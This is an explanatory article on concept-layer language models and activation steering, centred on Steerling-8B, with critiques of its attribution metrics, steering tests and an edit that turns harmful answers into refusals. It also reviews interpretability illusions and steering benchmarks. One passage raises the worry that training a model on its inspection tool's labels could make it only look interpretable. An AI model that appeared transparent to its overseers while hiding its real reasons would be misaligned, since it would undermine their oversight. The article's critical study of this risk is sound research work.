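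Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked (blank) tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order. The concept layer doesn't require diffusion, and Guide Labs also trained smaller models that have the layer but write one token after another, from left to right.

### Labels for a trillion tokens

Steerling's training text contains 1.35 trillion tokens, too many to label by hand. Guide Labs had another language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, write short tags for 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. The company then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. Some are topics, such as English football, and others describe tone or style. A separate model, trained for this task, labelled all 11 billion chunks in the training text with these concepts.

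A label covers a whole chunk. It indicates that English football comes up somewhere in the passage, but not which tokens are about it.

### Three parts of one activation

The concept layer sits after the last of the transformer's 32 layers, just before the output layer that scores each possible token. Let *h* be the activation that arrives there for one position in the text. A small network reads *h* and gives every labelled concept an activation *kᵢ* between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector *Kᵢ*, called its embedding. Multiplying the two and adding up gives the known part of *h*:

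*k̂* = *k*₁*K*₁ + *k*₂*K*₂ + …

A second network does the same for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels and take on whatever meaning training gives them. Their sum is *û*. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the examples include British spelling, the word "you" across six languages, and broken Unicode. Whatever the two sums miss is the residual:

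*ε* = *h* − *k̂* − *û*

The output layer receives *k̂* + *û* + *ε*.

### How training fills the parts

Steerling trains on the usual loss for predicting masked tokens plus three others. The concept loss has to compare activations at single tokens with labels for whole chunks. If a concept's activations at the tokens of a chunk are *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, the probability that it appears at least once is

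1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)…

With activations of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, this comes to 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.78. The loss is small when this probability is close to the label, so one clearly active token is enough. But 150 tokens with an activation of 0.01 each also give about 0.78, so the loss alone doesn't ensure that a concept becomes active where the text is about it.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of *h* after subtracting the known concepts, using their true labels. The independence loss discourages the unknown part from repeating the known part. For a batch of *B* tokens, first subtract from each of the *d* numbers in *k̂* and *û* its average over the batch. The loss is then

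Σ*ₐᵦ* (Σ*ₜ* *ûₜₐ* *k̂ₜᵦ*)² / [*d*²(*B* − 1)],

where *t* runs over tokens and *a* and *b* run over the numbers in the two vectors. It is large when a number in *û* tends to rise or fall along with a number in *k̂*. Like concept whitening, this removes correlations but not other kinds of dependence. Guide Labs argues that correlations are what matter for attribution, because the only step after the concept layer is linear.

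The remaining measure is meant to limit leakage, which was worst in jointly trained bottleneck models. Steerling began training with the true labels in place of the predictions. The share of true labels fell to half by the midpoint of pretraining and then to zero during mid-training, a final run of 150 billion tokens.

Guide Labs tested this schedule on models with about a billion parameters. Letting the share of true labels fall to zero during pretraining didn't hurt text prediction, but it weakened the link between the embeddings and the names of their concepts. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the tokens its embedding makes more likely. The average rating was about 3.7 when half the labels stayed true and 2.6 when none did.

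The separation between known and unknown concepts also got worse late in Steerling's pretraining. The independence loss was near zero for the first two thirds of the run, then rose to a peak of about 2.7. Guide Labs blames the combination of a smaller share of true labels and a schedule that masked more and more of the text. Mid-training, which added a penalty for correlations between the residual and the known part, lowered the loss from 1.91 to 1.55.

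### Why exact attribution proves little

An earlier post, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describes the concept layer as removing the direct path from *h* to the output. Keeping the residual puts that path back:

*k̂* + *û* + (*h* − *k̂* − *û*) = *h*

The output layer receives exactly what it would receive without the concept layer, so deleting the concept layer from the finished model would not change the model's output when no edits are made.

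The score of a token *y* is the dot product of *h* with that token's vector *W*, so it splits into three contributions:

*h·W* = *k̂·W* + *û·W* + *ε·W*

This split is exact, as Guide Labs says, but it is exact for any *k̂* and *û*, including meaningless ones. For example, *h* = (2, 1) and *W* = (1, 1) give a score of 3, which the table splits using two invented sets of concepts.

| | Known | Unknown | Residual | Total |
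|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible concepts | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.1) | (2, 1) |
| Contribution | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Random concepts | (−4, 1) | (1, 3) | (5, −3) | (2, 1) |
| Contribution | −3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction comes from concepts by adding the sizes of the known and unknown contributions, ignoring their signs, and dividing by the total for all three. The sensible concepts score 90%, but the random ones still score 78% (7/9) because large contributions count even when they cancel out. A high score is therefore weak evidence unless something in training made the concepts useful.

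During training, Steerling randomly switches off the residual, or parts of it, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training. This dropout is meant to make the model put what the output layer needs into *k̂* and *û*, since with the residual off, it predicts well only if they contain that information. Substituting the true labels may also push the model this way, as long as the residual isn't recalculated to cancel the substitution.

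Dropout pushes information out of the residual, but that information can go into the unknown part instead of the labelled concepts, and the reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to absorb it. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, reports that concepts account for over 84% of each prediction, but this figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts.

Two experiments tested how much the models need the residual. According to the announcement, removing it from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In the other, Guide Labs trained a smaller model that never had a residual, and it did much worse than the same model with one. Its loss stayed higher throughout training, and it scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how a passage continues, compared with 36% for the model with a residual. Guessing would score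 25%.

These results can both be right if the residual matters mainly as a path for gradients during training. Gradients from the prediction loss don't pass back to the transformer through the unknown part, so without a residual the transformer would have to learn to predict text mostly through the labelled concepts. That would make training much harder, even if the finished model could do without the residual. Nobody has tested this explanation, and none of the seven design comparisons in the technical report varies the dropout rate. The concepts' share did rise from 85.1% to 87.6% in mid-training, when the dropout rate tripled, but several other things changed too.

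### Steering by adding an embedding

To steer towards a concept, Guide Labs takes its embedding *K*, rescales it to a vector *e* of length 1, and adds *γe* to the activation at every position that is still masked. It does this at every layer from a chosen one onwards. The strength is

*γ* = *τ* / (largest value of *e·W* over all tokens),

where *τ* is the same for every concept. Suppose *τ* is 10. If a concept's direction raises its favourite token's score by 0.5 per unit of length, *γ* is 20. If it raises it by 2, *γ* is 5. The calibration covers a single addition that the output layer reads directly. Injecting the direction at ten layers adds it ten times, and the layers in between may strengthen or cancel it.

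This is the usual way of steering, except that *e* comes from the model's own parameters. Clamping the concept's activation *k* to 1 instead would change each token's score by exactly (1 − *k*)*K·W* if the residual stays as it was. If the residual is recalculated afterwards, it cancels the change and the edit has no effect.

Adding *γe* to *h* activates the concept only if the concept layer detects the change, and often it didn't. When Guide Labs tried steering on a late pretraining checkpoint, roughly a third of concepts never became active at any strength. The company links this failure to less frequent concepts. The added vector still reaches the output when this happens, because the residual carries whatever the concept activations don't capture.

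Suppression has two steps. The first adds the direction with a negative *γ*. The second lowers each token's score in proportion to *e·W*, but only where *e·W* is positive. Without that condition, the second step would raise the scores of tokens on the opposite side of the direction. For a concept about publishing, subtracting without the condition lowered the scores of "Publisher" and "Penguin" but raised those of "problem" and "breakpoints". The same thing happened with cyan in the colour autoencoders when it was at the opposite end of red's axis.

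The second step works much like a penalty on a list of words. It makes "Penguin" less likely even in a text about Antarctica, and it can't suppress a sentence about publishing that uses none of the usual vocabulary.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a more direct method that removes the concept's contribution inside the concept layer. Nguyen, a researcher at Guide Labs, illustrates it with a prompt about a landlord who won't return a deposit. Neither he nor the technical report gives a success rate for suppressing a single concept.

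### How well steering worked

Guide Labs has published two tests of steering towards a concept. The first, by Nguyen, used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The second, in the technical report, used 72 randomly chosen concepts, a fixed prompt and 128-token replies. In both, a Mistral model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The harmonic mean of the two average scores is low if either average is low.

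| Test | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | None | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| | Steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| Guide Labs, before mid-training | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Guide Labs, after mid-training | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The concepts hardly ever appeared without steering, so steering clearly works. But a score of 1 means the concept is present only weakly or indirectly, so the typical steered text scores well below the maximum.

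Prompting, which put the concept's name and description before the text, did better overall than steering. It expressed the concept a little less strongly but produced far more fluent text. Even after mid-training, steering scored slightly below prompting on the model before mid-training. Guide Labs gives no prompting score for the mid-trained model, which probably follows prompts better too. The tests also don't include a post hoc direction, so they can't show whether the built-in embeddings steer better than one.

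Taking the harmonic mean of average scores can overstate how well a method works. If half the texts scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, even though every text had failed. When Guide Labs instead calculated the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, steering scored 0.843 before mid-training and 0.963 after.

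Another weakness is that the technical report's judge, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, also wrote the tags behind the concept library. If it misclassifies sarcasm, for example, the labels and the scores may share the error. The tests measure whether steering produces the intended concept and whether the text stays fluent and coherent, but not whether steering changes other concepts.

### Training the model to accept steering

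Guide Labs blamed the poor fluency and inactive concepts on Steerling having been trained without injected directions. It therefore added four short steering phases near the start of mid-training, using about 400 million tokens with token-level labels. During these phases, it injected a concept's embedding at tokens labelled with that concept and trained the model on two extra losses. One pushes the concept's activation towards 1, and the other pushes the output towards words that are unusually common in texts about the concept.

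The company tested the steering phases by running a shorter version of mid-training, on 10 billion tokens, with and without them. Without the phases, training on the new text raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208. Adding them raised it only to 1.244 but raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139, so the phases mostly made steered text more fluent. General benchmark scores barely changed.

In the full 150-billion-token run, quality ended at only 1.064. The model may have partly lost the skill after the steering phases, which came early in that run, though the mix of training text was also different.

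### Turning harmful answers into refusals

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes the company's most practical test. It took harmful requests from WildGuard, a dataset for testing safety, and edited the base model, which had not been trained to refuse. One edit suppressed concepts that were active during harmful answers. The other, a form of clamping, replaced the prompt's concept activations with those of the reply "I cannot help with that". The share of requests that got a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%.

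Guide Labs reports that this effect was larger than that of fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA, not Steerling. The post also gives no results for harmless requests, which is a more serious gap because forcing the same refusal onto every prompt would bring the harmful share to zero while making the model useless.

The developer ran all of these tests. Anyone can download the model, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running it on a desktop machine, but no independent measurement of its steering seems to have appeared. The published tests also use base models. In June, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an invitation-only platform built on a version of Steerling fine-tuned to follow instructions, but there are no published steering scores for that version.

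### Could the labels be decoration?

Soon after the release, a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* raised the suspicion that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls such training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the tool meant to inspect it.

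In the steering tests, adding a concept's embedding makes the model write about that concept, so the embeddings are not arbitrary. The result from before mid-training is more convincing because the model had not yet been trained to respond to injected embeddings. After mid-training, steering partly measures how well the model learned to produce particular words in response to particular vectors.

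But the objection is about the labelled activations, and steering largely bypasses them. It changes *h*, and the output changes with *h* even if the concept's activation doesn't. A model could therefore pass this test even if the activations only described what the transformer had already computed. An ordinary language model also has directions that make it write about a given topic, but they don't prove that its reasons are transparent.

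Removing the residual comes closer to an answer, since the model kept most of its performance when only the concepts reached the output. However, the unlabelled concepts were still in place and could account for most of that performance. One could remove only the labelled concepts, or remove the concepts that rank highest for a particular answer and compare the effect with that of removing random vectors of the same size.

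The concept layer also has a limit that no such test can remove. It comes after all 32 transformer layers, so it can describe the transformer's final prediction of the next words, but not the steps that produced it. If Steerling refuses a loan application because of the applicant's name, the concepts active at the word "refuse" might well be about lending and risk rather than the name.

### Closing the bypass

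*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) inserted a concept layer into already trained language models while fine-tuning them. Its text classifiers have no residual, so their predictions have to go through the concepts.

ChatGPT proposed a few hundred concepts for each dataset, class by class. Then a small model that turns text into vectors scored how similar each text was to each concept. Scoring 560,000 texts took about 1.6 hours, whereas labelling 1,000 texts per dataset with a language model took 8.8 hours. The table gives the accuracy of the classifiers built on RoBERTa, an older language model.

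| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Concept layer, raw scores | Concept layer, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The adjustment closes nearly the whole gap with ordinary fine-tuning, but it puts information about the correct class into the concept labels. Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class from the one ChatGPT proposed the concept for. Suppose a negative review calls the acting superb and the film dull. If "superb acting" came from the list for positive reviews, its label for this review becomes zero. The unit then comes to represent something closer to "superb acting in a film the reviewer liked". Somebody who corrects it to match what the review says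 about the acting would wrongly push the prediction towards positive. The bird attributes had a similar flaw, since their labels partly revealed the species.

Sun and colleagues also built models that generate text, including a chatbot that detects toxic requests and lets people steer its replies through its concept units. They report that these models perform as well as standard ones. Generating text is a much harder test of a concept layer than sorting reviews, because a few hundred concepts can hardly determine the next word. Steerling has over 130,000 concepts, including unlabelled ones, and its developers still kept the residual.

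### Concepts or whole modules

GRAM also builds in control from the start, by giving each sensitive domain its own module. Switching off a module removes part of the computation. In contrast, removing a concept at Steerling's final layer changes the next-token scores but leaves all the knowledge in the transformer, where it can influence the text in other ways.

Steerling's concepts are much more specific than GRAM's modules, though. Its concept layer takes up about 4% of its parameters and has a separate embedding for each labelled concept. An editor can add several embeddings together to steer towards, say, tenancy law in a formal tone. GRAM needs a separate module for every subject, which suits a developer who wants to withhold virology from most users but would be an inefficient way to control tone.

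## How can one tell that an edit acted on the concept?

Steering can make Steerling-8B write about a concept even when the concept's own activation never responds. So an edit can have the intended effect without acting on the intended representation. Other edits remove something the network uses but barely change the output. The size of the change in output therefore doesn't show whether an edit acted on the concept.

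### Information that the network ignores

A probe can read a concept from numbers that have no influence on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the hidden layer is *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*.

The first unit holds a copy of the input *x*, so a probe could read *x* from it without error. But its output weight is zero, so editing it doesn't change the network's output.

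Real language models have plenty of room for such copies. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. Its output weights therefore map at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent directions to zero. A probe trained on the neurons can use information along those directions, but the MLP doesn't pass it on.

### Waking a dormant direction

The second unit in the small network is always zero, so a probe learns nothing from it, but changing its value would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant. They show that an edit along a mixture of an ignored direction and a dormant one can appear to control the concept.

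Suppressing a direction can appear to remove an input that the network still carries. Let *x* = 4, so *h* = (4, 0, 4), and let *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which mixes the first two units equally. Suppressing *v* subtracts (2, 2, 0) and leaves (2, −2, 4). The output is now 2 × (−2) + 4 = 0, and it would be 0 for any other input too. The third unit, which carried the signal before the edit, still holds 4. The output is 0 because the edit changed the dormant second unit in proportion to the input value in the ignored first unit, by just enough to cancel the third.

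Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived, John handed the milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal to later heads, through the residual stream, indicating which of the two positions held the repeated name. They edited this signal by patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction with the component from another input, in this case the same sentence with the two names in the opposite order.

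A search was trained to find the direction that most changed the model's preference between the names. A score of 0% means patching the direction had no effect, 100% means it removed the preference for the right name, and a score above 100% means it reversed the preference. In the residual stream after layer 8, the search found a direction that scored 140.7% and switched the model's answer in 74.8% of cases.

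They also searched among the neurons of layer 8's MLP, which the earlier research had found to play no significant part in the task.

| What they patched in the MLP | Score |
|---|---|
| All the neurons | −8% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP passes on | 13.5% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP ignores | 0% |

Patching one direction had a large effect, even though patching all the neurons, which includes that direction, had a slight effect the opposite way. Patching only the part of the direction that the MLP passes on had a much smaller effect, although patching only the rest had none. This is what one would expect if the direction combined an ignored direction with a dormant one.

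One can object that "ignored" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the small network's hidden layer would make *v* the direction that carries the signal. They reply that in a real model the new axes would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The alternative is that the MLP represents the order of the names twice, in two forms that cancel out. They consider this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

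Trained grouping should reduce this risk, because the trainer chooses the concept's location in advance instead of searching for one that changes the output. Makelov and colleagues also argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than edits to MLP neurons. But an editor can still clamp a reserved dimension to a value it never took in training, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to how the network normally uses that dimension.

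### When later layers compensate

An edit can also seem to fail because the rest of the network compensates for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how far the score of the model's preferred next token fell.

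Each layer adds something to that score directly, through the residual stream. When a layer at middle depths was disabled, later layers made up for about 70% of its lost direct contribution. If the layer had added 2 points, disabling it would lower the score by only about 0.6. One would expect a drop of at least 2 points, since later layers also lose whatever they would have computed from the disabled layer's output.

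Part of the compensation came from other attention layers. When McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed much more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's score but lowered it less once that score had dropped. Some researchers had suspected that compensation comes from training with dropout, which Steerling used, but the model McGrath and colleagues tested was trained without it.

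If suppressing a concept has little effect, the network may still have been using it, because later layers can compensate. An editor can check for this by comparing what each later layer contributes with and without the edit. Later layers can still supply the concept through other dimensions even if one dimension is clamped at every layer, as Ye and Cui did. McGrath and colleagues disabled whole layers, and they leave open whether later layers also compensate when someone removes a single feature.

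### Changing the angle and changing the length

Changing a network's activations by a large enough amount in almost any direction will change what it does, because the later layers then receive activations unlike any in training. This is partly why suppressed red came out as grey in the colour autoencoder. A language model changed this much may produce gibberish, and a test that checks only whether the unwanted behaviour has stopped would count that as a success.

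*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates two changes that steering usually makes at once. Adding a direction turns the activation towards the concept and changes its length. How far the activation turns depends on its original length. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8) point the same way, and both have a cosine of 0.6 with the first axis. Adding 1 to the first number raises the cosine to 0.89 for the short activation but only to 0.66 for the long one.

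Probes on seven language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters showed that truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity were represented in the direction of the activations, not their length. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe for the sentiment of film reviews was 92.5% accurate on the original activations, 92.4% on activations rescaled to length 1, and 53.4% when it had only the length. The other models and concepts gave similar results.

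Aparin and Gaintseva then varied angle and length separately. If *r* is the activation's original length and *u* is its part perpendicular to the concept direction *v*, rescaled to length 1, the edited activation is

*h′* = *βr*(*γv* + √(1 − *γ*²) *u*).

Here *γ* sets the cosine between the activation and the concept direction, and *β* multiplies the activation's length. With *β* = 1 the edit is a pure rotation, like the one Fraser and Wielopolski tried on red. The table shows the average gain on the target behaviour, in percentage points, and the factor by which the edit multiplied perplexity on Wikipedia text.

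| *γ* | Gain, same length | Perplexity, same length | Gain, 20% longer | Perplexity, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.1× | 0.8 | 1.1× |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 1.7× | 6.0 | 1.7× |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 8.0× | 7.3 | 6.2× |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 152× | 4.8 | 84× |

At *γ* = 0.7, the models still scored better on the target behaviour than they did without steering, but their perplexity was 152 times higher. The target scores did not measure this damage. The toxicity score, for instance, came from a classifier that detects toxic text, and broken text is rarely toxic. Steering at *γ* = 0.3 gave nearly all of the benefit with far less harm.

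Lengthening the activation hardly changed the gain but nearly halved the perplexity at the highest strength. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong rotation at constant length leaves too little room for everything else in the activation. The formula fits this idea. With *γ* = 0.7, rotating an activation that starts out perpendicular to *v* shrinks its original content to 71%, or to 86% if the result is made 20% longer. Adding a multiple of *v* to reach the same angle keeps that content at full size and makes the activation 40% longer. At high strengths, adding did much less damage than rotating in their tests.

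Length is only part of the explanation, though. Two other methods both preserve length and turn activations by the same average amount, but they distribute the turning differently between tokens, and one raised perplexity much more than the other. All the tests steered at a single layer, three quarters of the way through each model, using directions found after training.

### The controls

Each of the following controls tests a different explanation for a change in behaviour.

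| Control | What might explain the result instead |
|---|---|
| No edit | The behaviour would have occurred anyway |
| A random direction, with a change of equal size | Any disturbance that large has the same effect |
| The direction of another concept | Many meaningful directions have the same effect |
| Several strengths | The behaviour changes only when the output breaks down |
| Unrelated tasks | The edit damages the network in general |
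| A search for remaining copies | The network still represents the concept elsewhere |

When an edit suppresses a concept direction, a fair control subtracts a random vector as long as the one the edit subtracts. Simply suppressing a random direction changes almost nothing, because in a space with 3,072 dimensions, the component of a typical activation along a random direction is only about 1/√3,072, or 2%, of the activation's length. Any concept direction would look special by comparison. For the flags in Phi-3-Mini, the fair control would force the same number of unreserved dimensions away from their usual values by the same amount.

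The editor can search for copies of the concept by training new probes on the edited activations, both at the edited layer and at later ones, because a later layer may restore the concept. If a probe succeeds, a copy exists, but it may not affect the behaviour, as with the unit whose output weight is zero. To find out, the editor has to suppress the copy too and check whether the behaviour changes further.

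When an edit fails, one can also change the input instead of the activations to test whether the network could have produced the desired behaviour at all.

### A test with most of the controls

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used most of these controls on a small world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. The network predicted the motion of two discs that can collide, and stored its information about them in 192 numbers that it updated at every time step. Liu and Chen wanted to change one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity by editing those numbers once, then letting the network predict the next 12 steps on its own.

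The training data included such velocity changes, but nothing in the training assigned velocity to particular dimensions, so this was a post hoc edit. Liu and Chen recorded how 1,024 velocity changes altered the 192 numbers and extracted the directions that accounted for most of the difference. They also fitted a linear rule that computed an edit along those directions from the requested change and the discs' current positions and velocities. One or two directions were not enough, and four was the smallest number they tried that worked.

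They then fixed the method and trained three new networks to test it on. When they supplied the changed velocity as an ordinary observation, at least 92% of each network's predictions were accurate enough to pass, so the networks could produce the behaviour. The table shows how many predictions passed after the edit, out of 256 cases of each kind. To pass, a prediction had to get the new velocity and the later paths right and leave the other values at the moment of the edit nearly unchanged.

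| Network | Without collisions | With a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Liu and Chen decided in advance that at least two of the three networks must reach 80% on both kinds of case, and two did. A random edit of equal size did not reach the target in any network. The tests with no edit, the wrong disc and the wrong time also gave the expected results. A further experiment changed both parts of a disc's velocity at once. It included a new control that edited the right disc by the right amount but in the wrong direction, and this did not reproduce the intended effect either.

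This is good evidence that the edit changed the chosen disc's velocity and did not merely disturb the network, but weaker evidence about where the network represents velocity. The main results use a single edit strength, and the listed controls don't include a search for remaining copies. Liu and Chen also estimate that after one time step about 97% to 98% of the edit's influence lay outside the four directions. They conclude that an edit can enter the network's computation through these directions, but that the directions are not a self-contained store of the discs' motion.

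The controls mattered most when Liu and Chen tried to edit position instead of velocity. They shifted a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units, and at each size the edited predictions were accurate enough to pass in all three networks. But the predictions also passed with a random edit and with no edit. Editing the wrong disc should have given a worse result, but none of the networks passed that check. The shifts may have been too small for the test to detect. If the test allowed the same relative errors as the velocity test, it would have accepted a position that was wrong by more than 0.2 units, so a network could have passed even if the edit had no effect.

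## Does trained grouping beat directions found after training?

Liu and Chen changed a disc's velocity by editing a network that had not been trained to represent velocity in a particular place. People can steer ordinary language models in a similar way, so trained grouping has to beat the best post hoc edits, which have improved a lot since early 2025.

### Finding a direction in a finished network

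The simplest direction *v* found after training is the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Computing it takes only a small set of examples, but it also captures anything else that differs between the two sets of texts, such as the outdoor settings that appear with dogs.

Adding the same *v* every time also assumes that the concept moves every activation by the same amount. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) shows that most earlier steering methods amount to such a constant shift. Suppose one number in the activation has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 without the concept, and an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 with it. Adding 3 turns a value of 4 into 7, which is four standard deviations above the average for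 texts with the concept. The later layers may hardly ever have received such a value in training.

Their own method, Linear-AcT, fits a line to each number. Here the line would be 0.5*a* + 3, where *a* is the original value. This changes 4 to 5, only two standard deviations above the average. Linear-AcT cut toxic output by a factor of up to 7.5 in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with little effect on perplexity or on a test of general knowledge.

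Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of a finished language model. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them. A penalty keeps nearly all the latents at zero for any one input, so the autoencoder has to describe each activation as a sum of a few parts. For an activation *h*, latent *i* is

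*zᵢ* = σ(*h·eᵢ* + *bᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* and *bᵢ* are learned and σ sets small values to zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction *dᵢ*, and the decoder adds up *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … to rebuild *h*.

Another language model then writes a short description of each latent. Somebody who wants to steer the model towards the Golden Gate Bridge looks for a latent whose description matches and adds its *dᵢ* to the activations. Because there are more latents than dimensions, an autoencoder could in principle give each of the five features in the pentagon its own latent. But the five directions would still overlap, so adding one would affect its neighbours.

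### AxBench

In January 2025 these methods had no common test. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built one in *AXBENCH*, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included it. The Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary replies for contrast.

The researchers then steered the model while it answered ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

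They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Concepts steered better than with a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
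| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Ties count as half in the last column. Prompting beat every method that adds a direction. Wu and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Their own method, ReFT-r1, did best among those that add a direction. It learns a direction that both detects the concept and makes the model more likely to produce the example replies.

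Methods that detected concepts well did not necessarily steer well. The linear probe was one of the best detectors, but its direction steered worse than the sparse autoencoder's. One likely reason is that a probe is trained to separate examples as reliably as possible, so its direction can differ from the change the concept makes to the activation. Suppose a concept raises two numbers in the activation equally, but the first also varies a lot for other reasons. The probe will give most of its weight to the second number, so adding its direction will mainly raise the second.

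Some of the low scores may reflect the test's design. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and Gemma wrote the ones without, so the difference in means also contains any difference between the two models' styles. Wu and colleagues think the sparse autoencoders scored poorly partly because the descriptions of their latents tend to focus on single words and miss broader ideas. But steering got no better (0.157) when they used labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected the concept.

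*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also objects that AxBench's concepts are often very narrow and that its instructions are sampled at random rather than designed to test particular concepts. However, *CLaS-Bench* (2026) notes that supervised methods also outperformed sparse autoencoders on another benchmark, MIB.

Researchers still disagree about how well sparse autoencoders work for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines, and chooses the steering strength separately for each latent and description. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026), steering with sparse features beat steering with ordinary activations on five of six levels of thinking, from "remember" to "create", under AxBench's scoring. The gains were often small, such as 0.950 against 0.907 for "understand".

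### Better edits in the same networks

The gap between steering and prompting led Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, to study how a prompt changes the activations. They gave a model the same reply twice, once after a request with a steering instruction and once after the request alone, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at each token. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas steering usually pushes equally hard at every token.

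Their edit therefore calculates a separate strength for each token:

*h′* = *h* + α max(0, *h·w* + *b*) *z*

Here α is the overall strength and *z* is the direction to add, while *w* and *b* determine where to add it. If *b* is −1, a token with *h·w* = 3 is pushed along *z* with strength 2α, and a token with *h·w* = 0.5 is not pushed at all. They trained *z*, *w* and *b* to make the edited activations match those produced by the prompt, without changing the language model's weights.

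The table gives AxBench scores for layer 20 of each model. Heyman and Vandeputte used the same concepts but added a direction at every layer.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained direction, fixed strength, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Trained direction, fixed strength, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained direction, strength set per token, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
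| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

In Gemma-2-9B, replacing the difference in means with a trained direction nearly tripled the score, even with the same layer and form of edit. So a post hoc direction may score low only because it was estimated badly. A study that compares trained grouping only with a difference in means would make the grouping look better than it is.

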